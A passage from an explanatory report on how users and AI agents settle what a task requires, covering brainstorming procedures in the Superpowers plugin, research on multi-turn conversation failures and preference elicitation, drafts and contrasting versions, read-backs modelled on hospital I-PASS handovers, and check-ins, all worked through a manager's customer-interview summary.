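|---|---|---|
| Finance director | Question about the reader | The manager answers "senior management" |
| Decision about the product | Question about the purpose | The manager answers "background" to save time |
| One page | Question about length | The system considers length too minor to ask about |
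| No names | Alternative with customer profiles | None of the alternatives shows individual customers |
| No March interviews | Sources in the design | The design mentions only "the customer interviews" |
| Undecided recommendation | Ending in the design | The manager approves it without thinking |
| What the director finds convincing | Nowhere | The manager can't easily put it into words |

March came up because the design named it. If the system had written "I'll use the customer interviews", it would have repeated the manager's own phrase, and the manager would have understood it the same way as before. The system could be specific only because it had looked in the folder first.

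Under version 7, the opening question might be what the finance director will do with the summary on Thursday. The answer would probably cover both the reader and the purpose. It would be less likely to mention March than a reply to the system marking "all 24 interviews are usable" as a guess.

### Can a model draw out what people want?

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) tested the questioning part of this procedure before Superpowers existed. GPT-4 questioned people for five minutes and then predicted their judgements on new cases. The 388 participants said which articles they would read, which email addresses a website should accept, or when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread.

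GPT-4 asked some people open questions and others yes-or-no questions, and gave a third group invented examples to judge. A comparison group wrote a short paragraph describing their preferences. The researchers measured the probability that GPT-4 then assigned to each person's actual answers.

Questioning beat the written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten when speed of learning also counted. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraphs in every setting, though the moral study was too small to confirm the difference. People generally found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing, and often less so.

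The email task shows why people may need something to react to. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one ending in ".edu". The concrete case showed that their description was wrong. In this task, predictions based on paragraphs were even slightly worse than predictions based on no information, although that could be chance. Vincent's alternatives and design sections may help in the same way, by giving the manager specific summaries to accept or reject.

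GPT-4 had to predict yes-or-no judgements in this study, which is much easier than producing a document, and each combination of task and method had only 20 to 30 participants. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) addressed the same problem. More recent attempts to choose good questions include *CLEAT* and the trained questioners of M R and colleagues. All of these study the questions alone, without the alternatives, written design and approvals that follow in Vincent's procedure.

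### Why write it down and start afresh?

One drawback of brainstorming is that it gives the model the task in pieces. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) found that models do much worse when they receive a task this way.

Researchers split 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task into small pieces. One was a math problem about a boy called Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses two to melting every 15 minutes, and needs 60. In the split version, a simulated user first asked how long before Jay was ready for the snowball fight, then supplied at most one further fact per message. If a model answers before the user mentions the melting, it will give three hours instead of the correct five.

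Fifteen models attempted every instruction ten times in each format. They scored 39 per cent lower on average when they received the instruction in pieces over several messages. When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, the models kept 95.1 per cent of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

The models mainly became less consistent. Laban and colleagues define a model's *aptitude* on an instruction as its 90th-percentile score across the ten attempts, and its *unreliability* as the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16 per cent but more than doubled unreliability. Models tended to propose a full answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and keep that answer even as new facts arrived. They also gave too little weight to facts from the middle of the conversation.

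One of the six tasks, summarising about twenty documents, is close to the manager's task. GPT-4.1 scored 26.5 out of 100 when given the complete instruction and 13.3 when given it in pieces. OpenAI's o3 dropped much less, from 30.7 to 26.5.

The researchers also tried repeating the facts within the conversation, using two models on four of the tasks.

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
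|---|---|---|
| Complete, in the original wording | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece at a time | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One at a time, with every message repeating the earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One at a time, with all of them repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Repeating everything at the end closed only about half the gap. Models given the same facts in a fresh conversation scored roughly 14 to 18 points higher, presumably because they had no earlier wrong answers to rely on. This is the best evidence for the last part of Vincent's procedure, in which the agent writes the design into a file that another agent can follow without having seen the conversation. It also fits the *ICAE-Bench* finding that most models worked better from an organised document than from separate answers.

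Laban and colleagues similarly suggest that when a conversation goes wrong, ordinary users ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then take the result to a new conversation. But their single-message test used the original pieces, not a model's summary of them. A model that has already misunderstood the task may mix its own assumptions into the summary. The manager should therefore read the written design and add anything missing before a fresh agent receives it, because the new agent won't have the earlier conversation.

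The 39 per cent drop probably overstates the danger of a brainstorming session that follows the rules. The models were free to answer at any point, and their early answers caused much of the drop. Vincent's procedure forbids early answers, though Laban and colleagues didn't test such a rule. On the other hand, their simulated users always supplied every necessary fact, which real people often don't.

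The models were also older, but later studies suggest the problem persists. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 in conversations where the user added details, revised them or switched to a different task. Accuracy fell in most cases, by up to about 30 per cent of its original level, and it fell further when the changes were combined in more complicated ways. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) followed 542 programming tasks through eight rounds of requests. Depending on the model, between 40 and 73 per cent of the tasks lost something that had worked earlier, and later rounds rarely restored it. Those models included GPT-4o and others now well behind the best.

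The loss isn't inevitable. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested systems that look up documents before answering, and at least one model kept nearly all its performance when questions arrived in pieces. Consolidating the conversation removed the loss completely for some lookup methods. *SeDT* (2026) describes an approach by Liu and colleagues that rebuilds a single instruction from the conversation before the model starts work. If models come to do this reliably on their own, a fresh start will matter less, but the written design will still show the manager what the system has understood.

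### Does it beat starting at once?

None of these studies compares how often people accept the result, and how much total time they spend, when they brainstorm first and when they start immediately. Such a trial may exist elsewhere, but without one, support for the procedure as a whole rests on reports from its makers and users.

Vincent's blog, Massively Parallel Procrastination, quotes an example he gave on a podcast (*Open Source Ready Ep. 36*, 2026). A quick method produced a to-do app in 15 seconds, but the app lost its tasks when the user reloaded the page. A more careful five-phase process took 25 minutes and cost about $20. The comparison covers a whole way of developing software, including thorough testing, so it provides little evidence about the effect of the opening conversation. The quick method could also have run 100 times in those 25 minutes, and a user who noticed the fault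 might have fixed it with one more message.

Vincent's team has tested some individual parts, and not every sensible-sounding step helped. The procedure once had a second agent repeatedly review the design and the plan. NewReleases' *github obra/superpowers v5.0.6* reports that this added about 25 minutes without measurably improving the plans. The team ran five trials on each of five versions and got identical quality scores with and without the review, so it replaced the second agent with a short checklist. The "builder check" in version 7 brings back a second agent for a different job, but the release notes don't report whether it improves the results.

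The September release notes also report that the instructions for carrying out a finished plan had performed no better than running the agent without Superpowers, so the team rewrote them. In other tests described in the notes, every agent's program crashed in the same way on an input that the specification implied but never named, so even a written and approved specification can leave out something that matters.

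That release also introduced a cheaper mode in which one session carries out the whole plan. If that session also held the brainstorming conversation, it may lose some of the advantage of a fresh start. Massively Parallel Procrastination's *Superpowers 6* (2026) had earlier promised work up to 50 per cent faster and 60 per cent cheaper, but this describes an improvement over previous versions of Superpowers and doesn't show that using it is faster than working without it.

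Outside opinion is mostly favourable but divided. In *Superpowers* (2025), written when the plugin first appeared, the programmer Simon Willison called Vincent's process effective. Abrams recommended it in *The Superpowers Plugin for Claude Code* (2026), an article on a software company's blog, after using it on his own project. By June 2026, users on a large forum were disagreeing about whether newer models still needed it. MCP Directory's *Superpowers in 2026* (2026) reviewed that discussion and favoured keeping the habit of brainstorming and planning, but no longer recommended the whole system for everyone.

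Anthropic's *Superpowers* page lists about a million installations. This shows that many developers want something like it, but the count includes people who tried it only once. Impressions of time saved are also unreliable, as METR's first trial showed.

In a fair trial, researchers would ask people to write down the conditions a deliverable must meet, then randomly assign each task to brainstorming or an immediate start. They should count the time people spend answering, reading and correcting. They should also have some people spend the same amount of time writing a brief alone, to test whether any benefit comes from the brainstorming procedure or from the extra attention.

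### Are small tasks worth the trouble?

Vincent's position on small tasks has changed more than once. An early copy of the skill, Playbooks' *brainstorming_obra skill*, excluded clear, mechanical work. The later rule covered everything, even a to-do list or a change to one setting, because unexamined assumptions supposedly waste the most work on simple projects. The three paths came next, and version 7 now lets the agent do a quick, clear task immediately.

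The claim about simple projects is doubtful if it means that they waste more time in total, since a wrong assumption usually takes longer to undo in a large project, and Vincent's instructions give no figures to support it. It is more plausible that people examine their assumptions less when a task looks simple. The manager's summary looks simple, but the request for it left several important matters unstated.

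The time spent checking should still be in proportion to the time a mistake would take to fix. If the manager can approve a two-sentence proposal in half a minute and a mistake takes three minutes to fix, the approval is worthwhile when it prevents a mistake at least one time in six. If a full session takes 20 minutes and a mistake takes an hour to fix, the session has to prevent a mistake at least one time in three.

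Waiting for a person to respond can add hours. Releasebot's copy of the August notes describes a session that sat idle for almost nine hours, waiting for an answer to a question the agent could have settled itself. That happened while agents were carrying out a plan, but any step that requires approval can cause the same delay if the person has gone home.

The manager's realistic alternative to brainstorming may be the fuller brief, which took five extra minutes to write. Suppose a brainstorming session takes ten minutes. By the same calculation as for the brief, the extra five minutes are worthwhile if the session lowers the chance of an hour's rework by about 8 percentage points more than the brief does. It would easily do so for a manager who tends to forget things like the March interviews, but not for one who would have put them in the brief anyway.

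Doing clear tasks immediately saves time only if the agent can recognise them, and agents are poor at noticing missing constraints. In one session before version 7, an agent designed an iPhone app without asking about the platform, then built a web app. The new version therefore finds out which choices about platform, language and similar matters the user wants to make, even if the user skips the other questions. That rule would prevent the same mistake, but no equivalent rule covers a folder of interviews in which six are void.

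## What do drafts, read-backs and check-ins show that questions miss?

Questions work well for things the manager knows and can put into words, such as whether to leave out any interviews, but less well for the undecided recommendation or for what the finance director finds convincing.

*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first version feels wrong, so the user asks for a unique tone. The assistant asks what kind of tone, and the user can't say. The next essay is too emotional, and the one after that is too distant. The user realises only after reading both that they want a restrained account that still reveals something personal.

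In Kim and colleagues' model of this process, *I* is the set of requirements the user can already state. After each reply from the assistant, the set becomes

*I* ∪ {requirements that the reply raises and the user recognises as their own}.

People can't state a requirement they don't yet have in mind, so asking "What kind of tone?" doesn't help them find it. Reading an essay in a particular tone may help, because it gives them something to recognise. A question that names a specific possibility, such as "Should it be restrained but personal?", may do the same.

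### When the system finishes too early

Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) make a broader argument from the same observation in *Position: Alignment has a Fantasia Problem*. People often begin a task with an abstract goal and settle the details as they work. If they hand the task to an AI system at that stage and it returns a finished piece, the system has made decisions they hadn't reached yet. Jo and colleagues call this a *Fantasia interaction*, after the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to do his chores and falls asleep while it floods the room.

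They describe three ways this can go wrong. *Premature execution* means carrying out a request before the person has formed the intent behind it. For example, the system might recommend keeping the product when the manager hasn't decided whether to recommend anything. *False satisfaction* means the result pleases the person now but serves them badly later. The manager may be glad to have a tidy page on Wednesday evening but regret it once the finance director acts on it. *Anchoring* means an early output shapes what the person thinks afterwards, so the manager might reword the recommendation several times without considering whether to delete it. A system could guess all five settled facts correctly and still cause all three problems.

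Jo and colleagues think that training models to ask questions doesn't solve this, because the training is usually designed as if the user has a fixed goal and just hasn't stated it. They criticise two methods in particular.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) scored each of a small model's replies by how well the rest of the conversation went. Another model played the user, with a fixed goal such as reproducing a particular article. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) had a small model question simulated people whose fixed profiles it couldn't see, then trained it on its questions from the conversations that best predicted an ideal answer for each person. After two rounds of training, the model's answers beat the original model's on 72 per cent of tasks.

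Jo and colleagues gave both models eleven requests about writing, studying, maths and coding, with and without background on the user. In their view, CollabLLM often finished too soon. A student who was unsure about a matrix calculation got a complete worked solution, even when the model was told the student didn't understand why the method worked. STaR-GATE mostly had the opposite fault. When a user wanted to improve a paragraph about a girl playing football, it asked which parts of the user's background or social life would make the paragraph more meaningful.

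These cases are weak evidence. Jo and colleagues wrote the requests and judged the replies themselves, and both models are too old and small to represent current assistants. The published cases also seem to contain a mix-up. In at least four of the eleven, a reply supposedly written without the background mentions something found only in the background, such as the user's PhD. In all eleven, the reply that Jo and colleagues consider ideal begins by asking or probing, so they object more to poor questions than to questions in general.

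Results from other evaluations of CollabLLM conflict. In Wu and colleagues' own study, 201 people wrote documents with an AI assistant, and those using CollabLLM were 17.6 per cent more satisfied and took 10.4 per cent less time. These results don't rule out false satisfaction, which would also produce high end-of-session ratings. In Kim and colleagues' simulations, CollabLLM uncovered slightly fewer of the user's preferences than the model it was built from. Kim and colleagues attribute this to its tendency to ask questions that simulated users couldn't answer, which is almost the opposite of Jo and colleagues' criticism.

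Part of this disagreement comes from the simulated users. Wu and colleagues gave theirs a goal from the start, while Kim and colleagues designed theirs so that they couldn't answer general questions about preferences they hadn't formed. Each method therefore did well with the kind of user its designers had in mind. The manager resembles both kinds of user, with five settled facts and one open question.

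### Many people just want the result

One reply to the Fantasia argument is that people use AI systems to save effort and may not want help forming their goals. Jo and colleagues accept that this tension is real and that insisting on reflection could make an assistant paternalistic. When someone asks for the solution to a maths problem, the assistant can't tell from the request alone whether it came from a student who may need to learn the method or an engineer who may need only the answer.

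They suggest choosing between replying and asking for more context so as to minimise

E(*M*) + *λC*,

where *M* is the harm from an unsuitable reply, *C* is the cost to the user of supplying more context, and *λ* is the weight the developer gives that cost. This resembles the value-of-information rule, except that *M* also includes harm the user doesn't notice at the time. Jo and colleagues don't know what *λ* should be and think it may vary between people.

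A second reply is that a first version can teach people what they want, as the unsuccessful essays did. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier research on people who gave tasks to online workers, which found that they often clarified their own instructions only after seeing wrong results. The measure of premature execution that Jo and colleagues propose is compatible with this. For each reply, it multiplies

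*e* × (1 − *c*) × *B*,

where *e* is how firmly the reply commits to one version, *c* is how clear the user is about what they want (both from 0 to 1), and *B* is the work of revising the result. Suppose the system commits fully to a recommendation (*e* = 1) when the manager has almost no view (*c* = 0.1). If the manager can delete it in two minutes, the score is 1.8. If the whole page argues for it and takes 40 minutes to rewrite, the score is 36.

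Finishing a one-page summary at once is therefore often reasonable, since a current system can write one in a minute or two. But the manager has to treat the first version as a draft. If they forward it straight to the finance director, they may not realize what they wanted until after the director has made the decision.

### Rough drafts and contrasting versions

Petridis and colleagues compared what professionals wrote for a coworker with what they wrote for an AI system. Based on their interviews, they propose rough drafts, test runs and check-ins to help with long tasks, but they haven't built or tested any of these.

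A draft can sketch the whole deliverable, for example as a list of themes, or it can be a polished sample of one part. A sketch is better for checking what the summary will cover, and a sample for checking its depth and tone. The manager might ask for a list of the main complaints, with the number of customers behind each, and one finished paragraph about the most common complaint. The paragraph lets the manager judge what the director would find convincing without having to explain it.

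Contrasting versions can help the manager decide whether to include a recommendation. The system could write the last paragraph twice, once ending with the evidence, say that 7 of the 18 customers with valid interviews would miss the product, and once adding, "We should therefore keep it." The manager may read the second version and realise that the director will take this as the manager's own advice, and that they aren't ready to give it. Or the first version may seem evasive, and the manager may decide to include a recommendation after all.

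The choice of versions matters because if one recommended keeping the product and the other dropping it, the manager might pick the better argument and never consider leaving out the recommendation.

Kim and colleagues provide some evidence that offering options helps. They trained small models to switch between suggesting alternatives and developing a single version. In simulated creative writing, their best model uncovered 45.2 per cent of the user's hidden preferences, compared with 39.0 per cent for the same model when it was only instructed to help users discover what they wanted. These figures exclude preferences that every model or no model uncovered. The finished pieces improved less, meeting 33.7 per cent of the user's most specific preferences, compared with 30.8 per cent without the training.

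Kim and colleagues also tested journalistic articles, which are closer to the manager's summary. Training improved only one of their two models. They explain that articles share conventions, and that their models sometimes varied those conventions when they should have followed them.

They then asked 75 people to write a story, poem or essay with one of three assistants. Of those who used the trained model, 84 per cent rated the conversation at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80 per cent for the ordinary model and 72 per cent for the one that had only instructions. If the groups were equal in size, that is 21, 20 and 18 people out of 25, so the trained model led the ordinary one by one person. Some participants said the options prompted ideas of their own, while others found the options overwhelming.

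### How a draft can anchor its reader

Once the manager has read a draft, it becomes the starting point for every later version. If it groups complaints by theme, the manager will probably correct the themes and may not consider organising the page another way. Kim and colleagues cite research in which people found it hard to move away from complete, polished outputs. A draft good enough to send may therefore be a poor way to find out what the manager wants.

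Jo and colleagues propose measuring anchoring by how closely the final version resembles the system's early outputs. That measure alone can't distinguish a manager who got stuck on the first draft from one who got the right summary straight away. A better test would check whether people who saw different first drafts for the same task also ended up with different final versions.

Petridis and colleagues suggest that the system leave comments in its draft to mark uncertain points and possible alternatives. A visibly unfinished draft may also be easier to reject than a polished one. Contrasting versions should help too, but only with the features that differ between them. Kim and colleagues found that even their trained models often produced options that lacked variety. If two versions of the summary both used the March interviews, the manager might compare their endings and overlook their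 sources.

Before opening the draft, the manager could also write down what the director needs to learn. This takes a minute and gives the manager something to compare the draft with besides another draft.

### A small test run

In a test run, the system carries out the whole task on a small part of the material. Petridis and colleagues give the example of a literature review with only a few papers. The system might fail to open an important database, or the user might notice that it skipped a step. Some problems turn up in the test, so the user doesn't have to predict them all.

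The manager could ask for a trial summary of a few interviews, with a list of the files used. Suppose, as before, that the folder holds 24 interviews, six of them from March. If the system picks three at random, the chance that at least one is from March is

1 − (18/24 × 17/23 × 16/22) ≈ 0.60.

If it takes the first three by date, they all come from January and the chance is zero. Taking one interview from each month would guarantee one from March, though the manager would still have to notice it in the list.

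A test run is more useful for work that takes hours or costs a lot. If a full summary takes two minutes, the system might as well write all of it and present it as a draft.

### Lists of assumptions

The system can also list the choices it has made, for example, "I have kept this to one page, used all 24 interviews and made no recommendation." Reading this list takes much less time than answering a question, so it makes sense to include even assumptions that are very unlikely to be wrong.

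Suppose a line stating the assumption takes six seconds (0.1 minutes) to read, and a summary that includes void interviews takes 40 minutes to fix. If the manager always notices a wrong assumption, the line is worth including when the chance of a mistake is above 0.1/40, or 0.25 per cent. If the manager notices only half the time, the threshold rises to 0.5 per cent. Both are lower than the 2.5 per cent threshold calculated earlier for a one-minute question.

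The list should be short, because the manager might skim past the assumption about March if it were one of 40. The system should put first the assumptions that would do the most harm if wrong. As with questions, it can include only the assumptions it recognises.

### Read-backs and the evidence from hospitals

In a read-back, the receiver restates the task before starting work. A read-back helps only if it is more specific than the request. If the system writes, "I'll condense all 24 interviews, from January to July, into a page for senior management", the manager can see two mistakes.

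The best evidence that read-backs might help comes from medicine, where doctors hand over patients at the end of every shift. Many hospitals use a routine called I-PASS for these handovers. According to *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital*, the letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situational awareness and synthesis by the receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor restates what they have heard.

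*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) compared 10,740 admissions at nine hospitals before and after the introduction of I-PASS, a handoff program for trainee doctors.

| | Before I-PASS | After I-PASS |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients, events per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Unpreventable harm to patients, events per 100 admissions | 3.0 | 2.8 |
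| Length of spoken handover, minutes per patient | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Errors fell by 23 per cent and preventable harm by 30 per cent, and neither drop is plausibly due to chance. Unpreventable harm hardly changed, which is reassuring because better handovers shouldn't affect it. Spoken handovers took about as long as before.

The study had no comparison group, so other changes over the same period could explain some of the improvement. Three of the nine hospitals had no significant reduction in errors. The programme also included written handovers, training, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign, so nobody can tell how much the read-back contributed.

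Later studies suggest that improvements in handovers can last, but their effect on patients is less clear. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, analysed 705 handovers and found that eight of nine targeted elements were still better after 18 months. They found no significant difference in outcomes such as readmissions, although many other factors affect these outcomes. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit*, a small audit at a Sudanese hospital, also found improvements in every element, despite shortages and poor information systems.

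The most obvious difficulty is getting staff to keep using the routine, according to *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff*. It cites a 2016 study in which a structured electronic form raised compliance from 73 to 96 per cent and halved communication errors. AI systems may have an advantage here because developers can program them to produce a read-back every time.

Other parts of the medical evidence may not carry over. Doctors need similar kinds of information about every patient, so a fixed list can cover most of what matters, but a general list for office work is unlikely to mention void interviews. The incoming doctor also has much the same training as the outgoing one and may notice that something is missing, while an AI system has no similar reason to suspect a problem with the March files.

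A correct read-back may also predict an AI system's behavior less well than a person's. A doctor who can restate the plan will probably follow it, but coding agents often break instructions that developers have stated clearly. The manager should therefore compare the finished summary with the read-back.

### Check-ins at set points

A read-back comes before the work, but some decisions depend on what the system finds while working. Petridis and colleagues suggest that the user and the system agree in advance on when to check in, at milestones or when the system meets a particular kind of uncertainty. One of their participants compared giving an AI system a long job to steering a Mars rover, where a wrong command takes 18 minutes to arrive. But participants didn't want constant interruptions.

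The system can prepare for a check-in to make the user's decision easier. In one of Petridis and colleagues' examples, it isn't sure whether a literature review should include papers not yet published in journals. It drafts the review's argument both ways without waiting for an answer, then lets the user compare the two drafts.

The best time to check in about the undecided recommendation is after the system has analysed the interviews and before it writes the ending. Suppose it reports that 7 of the 18 customers would miss the product, 4 wouldn't and 7 didn't say. The manager may decide that the evidence is too thin for a recommendation. No question at the start could have produced that decision, because the manager needed the results to make it.

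Changing the plan partway through makes later mistakes more likely. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* separates the effect of changed intent from that of a longer conversation by adding repeated messages that change nothing. Accuracy fell when new changes of intent replaced those repeats. A check-in at which the manager simply approves should therefore do little harm, unlike one that changes the task.

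Training may reduce this problem. The same researchers briefly trained a small model on maths problems in which the user's intent changed, and its accuracy rose from 64 to 76 per cent. For now, if the manager decides at a check-in to leave out the recommendation, they should have the system rewrite the brief and then finish the summary in a fresh conversation, as they would after brainstorming.
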